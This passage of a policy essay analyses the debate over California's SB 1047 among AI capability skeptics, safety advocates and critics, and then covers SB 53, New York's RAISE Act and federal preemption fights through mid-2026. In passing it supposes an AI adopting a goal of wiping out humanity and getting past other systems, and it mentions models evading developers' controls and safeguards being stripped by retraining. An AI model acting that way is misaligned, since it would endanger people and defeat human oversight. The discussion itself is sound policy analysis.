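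The bill's final text supports Marcus on the range of harms. It excluded cases in which someone combined a model with other software and the model did not materially contribute to the harm. But Li was right that a developer could be liable for another person's actions. When testing a model, developers had to consider what others might later do to it, including retraining it or removing its safeguards.

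In June, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had raised a stronger version of Li's objection. The bill would have held a developer responsible for its model until someone else retrained it with nearly a third of the computing power used in the original training. The committee cited leaked figures suggesting that GPT-4 was trained on about 13 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). According to OpenAI, fine-tuning on roughly 200,000 tokens, or about one 65-millionth of that amount, is enough to start changing how a model behaves. The committee was not sure that anyone could guarantee a model's safety through all the retraining possible between that point and the bill's threshold. Wiener's later switch to "reasonable care" dealt with part of the problem.

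Li also claimed that the bill required a "kill switch" in every model above the threshold, and that this would devastate open-source development because programmers would hesitate to build on a model that somebody might delete. Marcus replied that, as he understood the latest version of the bill, the requirement did not apply to an open model once it had left its developer's control.

He was right on this point, and the information was already public. Wiener had said in Transformer's *Wiener: SB 1047 is 'not looking to cover startups'* that the shutdown rule applied only to models in the developer's possession, and had promised a clarifying amendment. Seven weeks before Li's article, the Assembly committee wrote that open-source users could "rest easy", and the final text also excluded downloaded copies from the rule.

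Marcus did not address a less dramatic danger to open source, which is that companies might keep their models private to avoid liability for what others do with them. Once a company publishes a model, it cannot take back the copies, and strangers may remove the safeguards. Li wrote more generally that developers would "pull back and act defensively", which seems plausible for the largest open models. A safety advocate might consider fewer open releases a benefit of the bill.

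Li also argued that SB 1047 would hurt small companies and universities. Marcus pointed out that most of the requirements applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train, and that a company able to spend that much is not "little tech". Li conceded that academic models were below the threshold at the time. She feared they would cross it if the government funded university research as generously as she thought it should. That could happen, but a university with $100 million for a single training run could presumably pay for a safety plan. Li wanted more public investment in AI but did not mention CalCompute, the public computing cluster proposed in the same bill. The August amendments later further protected small developers by adding the $10 million floor for fine-tuning, as Calvin explains.

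Finally, Marcus complained that Li offered no concrete alternative for dealing with weapons of mass destruction, large cyberattacks or AI systems that commit serious crimes on their own. She had said she favored AI governance and offered to work with Wiener, but her article contains no specific rule for any of these. Marcus wrote that he favored SB 1047 because no other serious proposal was available, and that he was open to discussing others. His reasoning holds only if the bill was better than nothing, which Li disputed.

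Marcus did not answer one of Li's objections, that SB 1047 ignored bias and deepfakes. She found this "most alarming," and about a week later he made much the same complaint himself. Li counted the omission against the bill, while Marcus took it as a reason to pass other bills as well.

Marcus assumed in his letter that Li had written in good faith, but Lovely accused her of "parroting" the talking points of Andreessen Horowitz, a large venture capital firm that led the campaign against the bill. The firm had recently invested in her startup, which *Fortune* had not told its readers. The investment is a good reason to check her claims, but her point about liability holds up regardless.

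### Why regulate large models if they are weak?

Marcus did not believe that making language models bigger would enable them to reason. He told Hendrix that investors had put perhaps $50 billion into that idea over two years without stopping the models from making things up. His favorite example was a riddle in which a man and a woman with a boat need to cross a river. A chatbot answered that the man should row across, leave the boat, swim back, somehow retrieve the boat and then fetch the woman. Marcus's ten-year-old daughter saw at once that the two could cross together.

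If size does not bring intelligence, it seems odd to single out models for their size. The reader who complained of "government certification to the hype" made this objection in the same comment under Marcus's August essay and called the bill "silly". The reader argued that language models "can't do anything but model language" and provide no information that people could not find elsewhere. A dangerous model of some future kind might cost less than $100 million and escape the rules. The reader called the bill a "gift to the industry", whatever the industry said about it, because it made language models sound more powerful than they were.

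Marcus had made part of this argument himself in *How Elon Musk, Sam Altman, and the Silicon Valley elite manipulate the public* (2024), an extract from his book published while the governor was considering SB 1047. He accused the big companies of spreading a story of imminent doom, which he said made their AI sound smarter than it was, raised their share prices and drew attention away from misinformation and cybercrime. If so, a law about AI catastrophes might seem to promote those companies' products.

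In the spring of 2023, Marcus explained why someone skeptical of AI's capabilities could still worry about its risks. He wrote in *AI risk ≠ AGI risk* that in the near term he was less worried about superintelligence than about "mediocre AI" that is unreliable but that huge numbers of people use and connect to other systems. He argued that power matters most and often comes down to access, since a fool with the nuclear codes could destroy the world. He noted that the company Adept had just raised $350 million to let language models operate almost any software, and he cited a Europol report on how criminals could use such models for fraud and terrorist propaganda. In his worst case, terrorists would use language models to help start a nuclear war or spread a pathogen worse than Covid-19. He had no idea how likely this was, but he did not think the probability was zero.

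A system can therefore do great harm while failing at simple tasks. A model that cannot solve a puzzle about getting two people across a river may still help a swindler write a message that convincingly imitates the victim's bank. This is a good reply to the claim that a law about catastrophes must assume highly intelligent AI.

Marcus's theory does much less to justify the bill's threshold. If the danger comes from access, a law should cover systems based on how many people use them and what they can control, but SB 1047 used computing power and cost. A cheap model connected to the power grid could be more dangerous than an expensive one in a laboratory. Cost might be a rough guide to reach, since a company that spends $100 million on training presumably hopes for millions of customers. Larger models also tend to write more fluently, which helps a swindler even if the models reason no better.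 These points justify some kind of size threshold, but someone who started from Marcus's theory would probably have written a different bill.

The claim that the bill was a gift to the industry is harder to defend. According to Lovely, none of the major AI companies supported it in mid-August. Their opposition does not prove that the bill would have added nothing to the hype, since a company could welcome the hype and still fear lawsuits. But it suggests that they expected the liability to cost them more than the publicity was worth. If the reader was right that language models only repeat public information, the bill's exclusion for such information would have spared their makers most of the liability, leaving mainly the costs of audits and paperwork. The exclusion would not have covered a model that carried out a cyberattack itself.

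Marcus also worried about future AI. In 2023 he called LLMs a "dress rehearsal" for systems that might be even harder to control. He used the phrase again at an event in December 2025, where he said that "you can't really align" LLMs (Axios, *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI*, 2025). He still thought LLMs would probably never bring the revolution their makers had promised, though AGI could. For someone with this view, a law on today's large models is useful practice even if those models are a technical dead end.

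### Whether other capability skeptics joined him

Marcus may have been the only prominent capability skeptic who campaigned for SB 1047. Techdirt's *Gavin Newsom Vetoes Terrible AI Bill 1047, But Brace For Something Worse* described the supporters as a "really weird combination" that included "AI doomers" and "AI haters". But a person can hate AI without doubting its abilities, as an actor may because it imitates actors well. Véliz's criticism of the amendments suggests she preferred the stronger version, but her objections concerned enforcement and did not depend on what language models can do.

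Marcus cited Bengio, Hinton and Russell as allies, all of whom take the risk of extinction seriously. His support for SB 1047 is good evidence that one well-known skeptic could work with safety advocates, but weak evidence about skeptics in general. One reader who called the bill silly opposed it because they had an even lower opinion of language models than Marcus did. LeCun shared Marcus's view that LLMs were an "off-ramp" on the road to AGI, but in June 2024 he asked whether SB 1047 would mean the end of California's technology industry.

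## Why other skeptics opposed SB 1047

LeCun opposed SB 1047, although Marcus, who held similar views of language models, supported it. In September 2024, Hinton endorsed a letter in which employees of leading AI companies asked Newsom to sign the bill. The next day, LeCun said that many of the bill's supporters had a "distorted view" of what AI would soon be able to do. According to VentureBeat's *AI safety showdown*, he thought they were inexperienced, naive about "how difficult the next steps in AI will be", and far too impressed by their employers' lead.

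### Where LeCun and Marcus part

Judging by his public remarks, LeCun seems to reason that current systems are a long way from human-level intelligence and that closing the gap will be hard, so systems that could cause a catastrophe are not close. On this view, rules to prevent one are premature and would do damage in the meantime, above all to open-source developers.

Marcus holds the same view of current systems, but he argues that their unreliability is a reason to regulate now, because companies are already releasing error-prone products to huge numbers of people.

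LeCun and Marcus disagree about whether only a highly capable system can do catastrophic harm. LeCun needs that premise to conclude that weak systems are safe. Marcus rejects it because he thinks the harm depends on how much power people give a system. Someone who accepts the premise will see each disappointing new model as weakening the case for regulation, while Marcus sees a disappointing model that millions of people rely on as a reason to regulate.

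The technology industry also used LeCun's premise. The *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), from the technology trade association NetChoice, quotes research concluding that language models "cannot learn independently or acquire new skills" and so "pose no existential threat to humanity". Even if that is right, it is a weak objection to SB 1047, which applied to harms far short of extinction, starting at $500 million of damage. A criminal can also misuse a model that learns nothing on its own.

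Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor, came closer to making the full argument from AI's limited intelligence to opposing the bill. In Stanford Law School's *Is a “Rogue AI” Catastrophe Coming?*, he said that most people who worry about rogue AI are confusing an ability to sound intelligent with real intelligence. He accepted that autonomous weapons were dangerous but thought the rogue AI risk "significantly overstated", and he doubted that the bill's benefits were worth its costs. Marcus could agree with Lemley about intelligence and still disagree about risk, because people are more likely to trust a system with work it cannot do if it sounds intelligent.

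Skeptics also differ about when to regulate. Mike Knoop, co-founder of the automation company Zapier, had just launched a prize for AI that can solve unfamiliar puzzles, because he had concluded that making language models bigger would not produce AGI. In Sequoia Capital's *Zapier’s Mike Knoop launches ARC Prize to Jumpstart New Ideas for AGI*, he called the usual account of a superintelligence disaster a "mythical story" that rests on theory. He wanted regulators to look at what systems can and cannot do before deciding, and he expected progress toward AGI to be gradual enough to give them time.

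Scott Aaronson, in *In Support of SB 1047*, drew the opposite lesson from gradual progress. Aaronson, a computer scientist who had just finished two years' leave at OpenAI, thought that a sudden leap to superintelligence would make the bill "a piece of tissue paper in the path of an approaching tank". He thought a law like SB 1047 would help most if the dangers grew slowly enough for governments to respond step by step. Knoop and Aaronson could agree on the forecast and still disagree about the bill. The case for the bill then depends on whether legislators would act once the evidence arrived, and Aaronson saw little chance of Congress doing so soon.

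Aaronson also argued that people who thought current AI too weak to hurt anyone should not object to a liability law, because it has serious consequences only if serious harm occurs. A company that puts the chance of a $500 million disaster at one in a million should expect to lose $500 to such a law. A reader replied that the bill also required safety plans in advance, and that companies would all file much the same plan, since copying everyone else is the best defense in court. If the shared plan had a flaw, every company would have it. The worry is reasonable, because the bill would have had courts compare a developer with its competitors. But as Brookings pointed out, tort law already required AI developers to take reasonable care, so they may have had some incentive to copy one another anyway.

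### Ng's case for regulating uses

Andrew Ng, who founded the Google Brain research team and co-founded the online-course company Coursera, doubts AI's danger but not its abilities. In *Written Statement of Andrew Ng*, prepared for a 2023 Senate forum, he compared AI with electricity and expected it to help with climate change and pandemics. He could see no "plausible path" from AI to human extinction.

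Ng offered an illustrative calculation of the chance that AI wipes out humanity in the next hundred years. He put the chance that a leading AI system adopts a goal that involves doing so at less than 1 in 1,000. He gave less than 1 in 100 for the other leading systems failing to raise the alarm or stop it, and less than 1 in 100 for its gaining the means to kill everyone. The product is less than 1 in 10 million. Ng called his assumptions debatable, and the last two numbers are the most doubtful, because a system clever enough to get past the others would also be better than most at obtaining weapons. If each of those two chances were 1 in 10, the result would be 1 in 100,000, a hundred times higher. The calculation also leaves out harms short of extinction.

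On lesser catastrophes, Ng argued that AI helps defenders by finding security flaws they can patch, though he worried about a nation state attacking a small bank. He compared asking an AI for help with a biological weapon to asking ChatGPT how to win an Olympic medal, since the advice may be sound but the work remains very hard.

Ng's main argument against SB 1047 does not depend on any view of AI's abilities. He distinguishes a technology, which people can put to many purposes, from an application, which has one. An electric motor can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb, and its maker cannot control which. In TIME's *The Problem With California's AI Bill* (2024), he argued that legislators should therefore regulate applications rather than the technology. He welcomed a Senate bill against pornographic deepfakes and federal action on fake product reviews. Newsom made a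 similar complaint in his veto message a month later.

By August 29, when TIME published Ng's essay, the bill required only reasonable care. This made part of his argument out of date, since he had objected that no company can guarantee that nobody will ever misuse its technology.

Regulating uses instead of models also works better for some dangers than for others. A law on blenders works because a company makes the blender and regulators can inspect it. Someone who uses a model to design a pathogen is already breaking the law and does not apply for approval. Governments regulate explosives as well as bombings for much the same reason.

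Bengio (2024), in *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation*, reported that people were using an open-source model to generate child pornography on a massive scale. The developer's terms of use forbade this, but nobody could recall the model. Bengio concluded that for much more capable models, society could not wait until after release to act. He described himself as a lifelong supporter of open source but did not consider it good in all circumstances.

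Aaronson made the same point with an invented case, in reply to readers who complained that no developer could test for every modification that strangers might make. One company finds that its model can help start a pandemic, trains it to refuse such requests, and publishes it. A second person removes the refusals with a day of computing, and a third uses the result to kill ten million people. Only the third is a murderer, but Aaronson thought the first two had done something like reckless endangerment. If fear of liability stopped the company from publishing, the law would be working as intended. His answer is convincing when the company already knows about the danger, but less so when the company tested honestly and missed something.

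Ng had a stronger argument against the bill's threshold. He compared regulating large models to regulating high-horsepower motors, and pointed out that even a small model can give bad medical advice or help control a weapon. In his 2023 statement, he preferred to judge risk by an application's type and reach, with stricter duties for a chatbot with 100 million users than for a research project with 100. He also wanted Congress to make the largest platforms share information with government agencies, academics and journalists.

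A rule based on how many people use a system would also have suited Marcus's theory of danger better than SB 1047 did. But the number of users is a poor guide to the risk of biological weapons, because one user is enough to cause harm.

### Lofgren and the harms already happening

Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, wrote to Wiener on August 7, 2024, that there was little scientific support for the idea that advanced models would cause mass casualties, but ample evidence of discrimination and misinformation (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). Her letter expressed no doubts about AI's abilities, and said that advanced models were already having a large economic impact.

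She also argued that the bill was premature because it relied on tests and federal guidance that did not yet exist, so a developer could not tell with confidence whether a model might cause a critical harm. She cited a federal report from the previous month that advised the government to monitor open models rather than restrict them. She supported the whistleblower rules and CalCompute, so she might have supported a bill made up mainly of those parts.

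Eight House Democrats from California, including Lofgren, wrote to Newsom on August 15. Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024) quotes their complaint that the bill was skewed toward "extreme misuse scenarios and hypothetical existential risks". Including misuse made the description fairer, since much of the bill dealt with people using AI to build weapons or attack infrastructure.

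In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, Wiener (2024) told Lofgren that the bill did not focus on "Terminator" risks, whatever one thought of them. He listed nine other bills, on subjects such as deceptive election advertising, sexual deepfakes and automated decision tools, to show that the legislature was also addressing present harms. He said that about thirty of the session's fifty or more AI bills were still pending, and that some of the technology companies opposing SB 1047 also opposed several of the others.

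This is a good answer to the charge of neglect, but not to Lofgren's point about evidence. For evidence, Wiener cited an expert who had tested a leading model's knowledge of biological weapons and said such tools had gone from "absolute crap a year ago to being quite good".

Lofgren wanted evidence that advanced models were leading to mass casualties or dangerous weapons, while Wiener thought it enough that tests showed the models acquiring dangerous skills. Lofgren's standard guards against laws based on imagined dangers, but it is hard to meet for a law meant to prevent the first disaster. Wiener's standard depends on trusting the tests, which a capability skeptic who thinks language models only repeat public information would probably not do. Marcus's argument doesn't depend on either kind of evidence about biology, because it rests on errors that anyone can observe.

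Wiener responded to the concern about missing standards by pointing to a detailed draft that the federal standards agency had published in July and to the companies' own promises at a summit in Seoul. He argued that a legislature that waits for complete clarity will never pass anything. That is probably true, but a developer could still have faced a lawsuit over an unsettled standard of care. When Newsom vetoed the bill, Lofgren praised him and repeated that rules on AI risk should rest on "empirical data" (House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024)).

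### What other skeptics said

The bill's opponents also agreed on an outcome without agreeing on the reasons for it. By mid-September, 228 people, including LeCun and Knoop, had signed *Open Letter*, a petition asking Newsom to veto the bill. It took no position on how capable AI was. One signatory, a manager at a software company, called AI "overblown marketing", while another, who had co-founded an AI company, wrote that AI could multiply the good in the world ten thousand times.

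| Person | View of AI's abilities | View of catastrophic danger | SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus | Language models are unreliable and a poor route to AGI | Possible even with mediocre AI | Supported |
| LeCun | Language models will not lead to human-level AI | Effectively no chance of extinction | Opposed |
| Lemley | Generative AI sounds intelligent but isn't | "Rogue AI" risk overstated | Doubted it was worth the cost |
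| Knoop | Useful, but scale alone will not bring AGI | Superintelligence fears rest on theory, not evidence | Opposed |
| Ng | As broadly useful as electricity | Extinction risk "vanishingly small" | Opposed |
| Lofgren | Already has a large economic impact | Little scientific evidence for it | Opposed, apart from some provisions |

The first four people in the table are capability skeptics, and only Marcus supported the bill. Ng and Lofgren doubted only the danger.

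Knoop shows that a capability skeptic can consider AI very useful. Contractors at Zapier used to write about ten automation templates a day, but with AI drafting the templates, they were approving about 1,000 a day. François Chollet, his partner in the prize and then a researcher at Google, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles* that scaling up a language model increases its skills and usefulness but not its intelligence. He defined intelligence as the ability to master unfamiliar tasks quickly.

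Chollet did not sign the petition. Neither did Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, or Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the Princeton computer scientists who wrote the book *AI Snake Oil*. It is unclear whether any of the four took a public position on SB 1047. Opponents of the bill cited Narayanan and Kapoor's work, but that does not mean either man opposed the bill. Lofgren cited a paper by Kapoor and colleagues when she wrote that there was little evidence of mass-casualty risk. In 2023, Ng had cited both men for the view that AI was already very good at avoiding accidental harm, though not harm directed by an expert adversary. That view is hard to reconcile with Marcus's argument that AI is unreliable.

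The AI Now Institute, a research group that supports regulation, was cautiously favorable. In its *What to know about landmark AI regulations proposed in California*, managing director Sarah Myers West welcomed the attempt to deal with harms before products reach the market. (The article gives no bill number, but the description fits SB 1047.) She added that many current problems remained, including biased algorithms that set workers' pay or decide who gets healthcare. Lofgren had made almost the same complaint but opposed the bill. Accountable Tech (2024), which campaigns against the power of technology companies, backed it. People concerned about present harms were therefore divided over the bill, as were people who doubted AI's abilities.

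### Employers, money and open source

Several opponents had ties to the industry. LeCun worked for Meta, which opposed the bill, though he signed the petition as a professor at New York University. Ng ran a fund that invested in AI companies and chaired the AI company LandingAI. According to Lovely, Lofgren had received hundreds of thousands of dollars from big technology companies and venture capital, and her daughter worked on Google's legal team. Partners at Andreessen Horowitz and employees of Meta and Nvidia also signed the petition.

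The bill's supporters had ties as well. Goldman (2024) reported in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* that the Center for AI Safety received money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation linked to effective altruism. Many people in that movement worry about extinction from AI. The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, also advised Musk's company xAI. Wiener's office helped arrange Bengio's article in *Fortune*.

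None of this proves a motive, and people with similar ties often disagreed. The AI employees who wrote to Newsom in September included staff of companies that opposed the bill. Aaronson, whose job at OpenAI had just ended and who had never received shares in it, publicly disagreed with the company. Lofgren's district covers much of Silicon Valley, but Wiener, who wrote the bill, represented San Francisco. Several of Lofgren's seven co-signers, listed by House Science Committee Democrats, represented districts hundreds of miles away in southern California, although they may have deferred to a senior colleague.

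Support for open source probably explains more of the opposition, at least among researchers. LeCun warned that without open models, "Meta will be fine, but AI start-ups will just die", and that academic research on large models would end. This is consistent with thinking that language models won't lead to human-level AI, since they could still be useful to startups. Ng argued that open models let outsiders find and fix safety problems.

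Academics also had a practical interest, because few universities can afford to train a large model and their researchers study the ones that companies release. Joseph Gonzalez, a Berkeley professor who signed the petition, said the bill would kill the open development that research depends on, including safety research. William Wang, a professor at Santa Barbara, feared that it would divert money from the university's core academic programs. Both men had a stake in the outcome, but their positions would also have helped them notice a real problem with the bill.

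Jeremy Howard, a researcher known for his work on open-source AI, took superintelligence more seriously than most of the bill's critics did. He opposed the bill because he feared it would leave advanced AI to the biggest companies. He told the NZ Herald that if their systems ever surpassed the human brain, those companies would have more power than any country, which he called "a recipe for disaster".

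## State AI laws after the veto and the attempts to override them

Fei-Fei Li, whose attack on SB 1047 Marcus had answered in August 2024, soon helped shape the law that replaced the bill. On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that Li and two other experts would advise California on frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. The others were Jennifer Chayes, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice who heads the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

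Their working group published its final report in June 2025. It recommended that developers disclose how they test their models, outside experts check the results, the law protect whistleblowers, and companies report serious incidents. The group took no position on any bill, but it argued that governments should prepare for some dangers before anyone observes them, since nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do great harm. This view of evidence is closer to Wiener's than to Lofgren's, although Li, like Lofgren, had opposed Wiener's bill.

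Li may not have changed her mind. Her main complaint about SB 1047 was that it would make developers liable for what other people did with their models, and a disclosure rule doesn't do that. She also shared the work with her co-leaders and a larger group of researchers, so it is hard to say which arguments are hers.

### A narrower law in California

Wiener used the report to shape SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047, and it became the first US law aimed at catastrophic risks from AI. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, as SB 1047 would have, but most of its duties apply only to companies with yearly revenue above $500 million.

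Those companies must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they test for catastrophic risk, what safeguards they use, and how they deal with the possibility that a model will get around their controls. "Catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The companies must give employees an anonymous channel for raising concerns. They have 15 days to report a serious safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and much less if lives are in imminent danger.

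SB 53 kept the whistleblower protections and the plan for CalCompute. It dropped the ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk, the shutdown capability, the yearly outside audits and the checks on customers of computing clusters. The largest fine is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of revenue for a company just over the threshold.

The biggest loss is probably the duty of reasonable care. Under SB 1047, a court could have judged whether a company's safety plan was good enough. A company that publishes a mediocre plan and follows it has mostly complied with SB 53, although ordinary tort law still applies if somebody gets hurt. Skeptics and safety advocates can easily agree on a duty to publish a plan, but it requires less of companies than a duty of reasonable care.

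Newsom complained in 2024 that a law covering only the largest models could create a false sense of security. SB 53 leaves out smaller models too, and it adds a revenue test, so a small company with a dangerous model escapes most of its requirements. Newsom seems to have decided that this gap matters less when the duties are lighter. The law's effect depends on how officials apply it, and *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) argues that California's choices will influence AI governance well beyond the state.

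### New York's compromise

New York's legislature passed a tougher bill in June 2025, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, sponsored by Assemblymember Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes. Technology companies lobbied against it for months, and Governor Kathy Hochul first proposed replacing nearly all of it with a copy of California's law. The legislators resisted, and she signed the bill on December 19, 2025, on the condition that they amend it as agreed.

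| Provision | RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | RAISE Act as agreed with Hochul | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies with the main duties | Over $100 million in total computing costs | Over $500 million in yearly revenue | Over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Ban on deploying a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Yes | No | No |
| Usual deadline for reporting a serious incident | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days |
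| Largest fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million |

The agreed version also requires companies to describe their safety measures "in detail", whereas California requires them to describe only their approach. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the companies, which must fund it. The law is due to take effect on January 1, 2027.

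OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, and Anthropic both expressed support for the RAISE Act. By then New York had agreed to cut the fines by 90% and drop the ban on dangerous deployments, so OpenAI's support doesn't show that it would now accept a law like SB 1047. Other parts of the industry remained opposed. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, announced plans to campaign against Bores.

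Illinois has since enacted its own law, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with the other two. The Illinois law requires an outside audit of whether a company follows its own safety framework, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. This restores, in a weaker form, one of the provisions that California had given up. Safety advocates have reason to value this process, in which one state passes a modest law and the next adds to it, and a federal ban on state AI laws would end it.

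### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a clause that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing laws on AI models, AI systems or "automated decision systems". When Congress preempts state laws, meaning it overrides or forbids them, it usually replaces them with a national standard, but this clause set no standard.

Marcus immediately opposed the moratorium. He and Katie Fry Hester, a Democratic state senator from Maryland, wrote an open letter that was adapted as an article. *On AI Policy, Congress Shouldn't Cut States Off at the Knees* (Hester and Marcus, 2025) called the clause "a major step backwards". Twenty states had laws on deepfakes in election campaigns, and Colorado had one on the use of AI in important decisions about consumers and employees. The moratorium would have blocked all of these and, they said, every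 state privacy law. They pointed out that it would also block laws making AI companies liable for catastrophes, such as the one California had tried to enact.

Hester and Marcus thought the clause probably violated the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states any powers the Constitution does not give the federal government. This argument is uncertain, and they half conceded that by predicting years of lawsuits over interstate commerce. Congress can override state laws when it sets its own rules for commerce. But the Supreme Court held in *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018) that a preempting law must regulate private parties and cannot just give orders to state legislatures. A moratorium with no federal rules behind it was therefore easier to challenge than ordinary preemption.

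Their political argument was stronger. Congress had passed almost nothing on AI, so stopping the states would leave nobody to regulate it. They cited a poll in which 82% of voters wanted a federal agency for AI. That is an odd figure to use in defense of state laws, but Marcus had long wanted such an agency. The poll came from the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, a think tank its founder set up out of concern about catastrophic risk, so Marcus, a skeptic, was using evidence from the safety camp.

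The moratorium's defenders said companies could not cope with fifty sets of rules. In *Expert Perspectives on 10-Year Moratorium on Enforcement of US State AI Laws*, Thierer, a fellow at the free-market R Street Institute, counted more than 1,000 pending AI measures and warned of "the Mother of All Regulatory Patchworks". He added that states could still have passed laws that applied to all technologies.

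A count of pending bills exaggerates the burden of state AI laws, because most bills fail and many that pass do little. Ball and Rozenshtein (2024), who argued in *Congress Should Preempt State AI Safety Legislation* that only the federal government should regulate models themselves, acknowledged that many state bills were minor, such as those creating committees to oversee a state's own use of AI. New York and California adopted the same thresholds for frontier models, and a company that reports incidents within New York's 72 hours will usually also meet California's deadline. Complaints about the burden are more plausible for laws on hiring or lending, which affect many smaller businesses and differ more from state to state.

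In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium clause. The margin overstates the opposition, since Ted Cruz, its champion in the Senate, voted to remove the clause once he knew it would fail. A second attempt to pass a moratorium was failing in Congress when a draft presidential order on state AI laws leaked on November 20, according to DLA Piper (2025).

### The executive order

On December 11, 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with burdensome ones. At the signing ceremony, he said developers needed "a central source of approval" (Hendrix, 2025, *Trump Signs Executive Order To Combat State AI Regulation*). The order spared some subjects, including child safety and state governments' own use of AI (Hayes, Schenck and colleagues,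 2025, *White House Executive Order Creates National AI Policy, Overriding States*).

The order cannot repeal a state law. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) has contested every federal attempt to preempt state AI laws since then, arguing that neither a president nor an agency has that power, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order, and six months later ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that states were increasingly regulating AI.

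After the Justice Department joined a lawsuit against Colorado's 2024 AI law and a federal court suspended the law in April 2026, the legislature did replace it with a weaker one. But Colorado's politicians had passed the original with open reservations and a delayed start date, so the order may only have sped up a change that was coming anyway.

### Who signed against preemption

The known signatures do not show that capability skeptics and safety advocates joined the same letters. Hester and Marcus's letter had seven co-signers, all Democratic state legislators, from Virginia, Connecticut, Colorado, Minnesota, New York and Vermont. Some were defending their own work, including Robert Rodriguez, who had sponsored Colorado's law, and James Maroney, who had spent years on a similar bill in Connecticut. Marcus was the only prominent capability skeptic on the letter, and no safety organization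 signed it. Sixty-two legislators from 32 states had signed an earlier letter that he and Hester cited.

A much bigger coalition formed late in 2025. In Demand Progress' *AI Executive Order a Giveaway to David Sacks & Big Tech* (2025), the progressive campaign group said it had led more than 250 organizations in urging Congress to reject preemption. Safety groups may well have been among them, but the number alone doesn't show it. Like most of SB 1047's supporters, few of the signatories are likely to have taken a position on AI's abilities in any case. (Skeptics and safety advocates did come together in broader declarations, including a September 2026 letter to the Senate.)

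The record shows people with very different concerns opposing preemption separately. Kak and Myers-West, who direct the AI Now Institute, rejected the "patchwork" complaint and defended state rules against AI applications they considered plainly unsafe. Sanders and Schneier (2025) wrote about energy use, copyright, unemployment and the mental health of chatbot users in *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has warned of disaster from powerful AI and called the ten-year moratorium "far too blunt an instrument". Weinberg quotes that phrase approvingly in *A "patchwork" of AI laws is a feature, not a bug*.

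### Why this cause attracts more groups than a bill

A group that campaigns for a bill has to want its particular thresholds, penalties and choice of dangers, whereas a group that opposes preemption only has to want one state law that preemption would block. Tech Policy Press' *Why Both Sides Are Right and Wrong About a Moratorium* describes a range of such laws. New Hampshire and Alabama had banned deepfakes in political campaigns, Indiana and North Carolina had outlawed AI-generated revenge porn, and Illinois had forbidden employers' hiring tools to infer applicants' race from their zip codes. If five groups each cared about just one subject (deepfakes, hiring, privacy, children or catastrophes), only the group concerned with catastrophes would have had much reason to campaign for SB 1047, but all five would have had reason to oppose the moratorium.

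People who want no AI laws at all can also join the opposition to federal preemption if they think states should decide. Several Republicans took that position, including Byron Donalds, the front-runner for his party's nomination for governor of Florida, who broke with Trump over preemption.

Capability skeptics could also support removing the clause without conceding anything about how powerful AI is. One reader had told Marcus that SB 1047 would certify the industry's hype, but that objection did not apply to a vote to let Colorado enforce its own law.

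The same breadth makes the agreement shallow, because it covers who may write the rules but not what they should say. The groups united most easily against preemption when they were offered nothing in return. In June 2026, two members of Congress proposed preemption with concessions in return.

### The bargain of June 2026

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act on June 4. The draft proposed disclosure rules like SB 53's and $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department that tests frontier models. Frontier developers would have to hire private auditors licensed by CAISI, who would judge whether a company's precautions were adequate. This goes further than Illinois, where auditors check only whether a company keeps its own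 promises.

In exchange, states would lose the power to regulate the "development" of AI models for three years, though they could still regulate "deployment". This seemed to suit people who worry about present harms, since most of the laws they support concern how companies use AI. But the distinction between development and deployment was blurry, and Transformer wrote that the clause might block some child-safety bills without replacing them. Safety advocates would have gained the audits but lost the chance to strengthen frontier laws state by state.

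They disagreed about whether to accept the draft. One side argued that federal oversight had to start soon and could not wait for a better Congress. But the AI safety advocacy groups Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Alliance for Secure AI opposed it, as did many others. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported one safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) described opposition from labor unions, consumer advocates and House Democrats.

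Stix and Maas had warned that agreements of this kind can break down over an unforeseen question. This one was strained but held, and the opponents still had different reasons. A union wanted to keep state protections for workers, while a safety group could object that the federal rules were too weak to justify overriding state laws.

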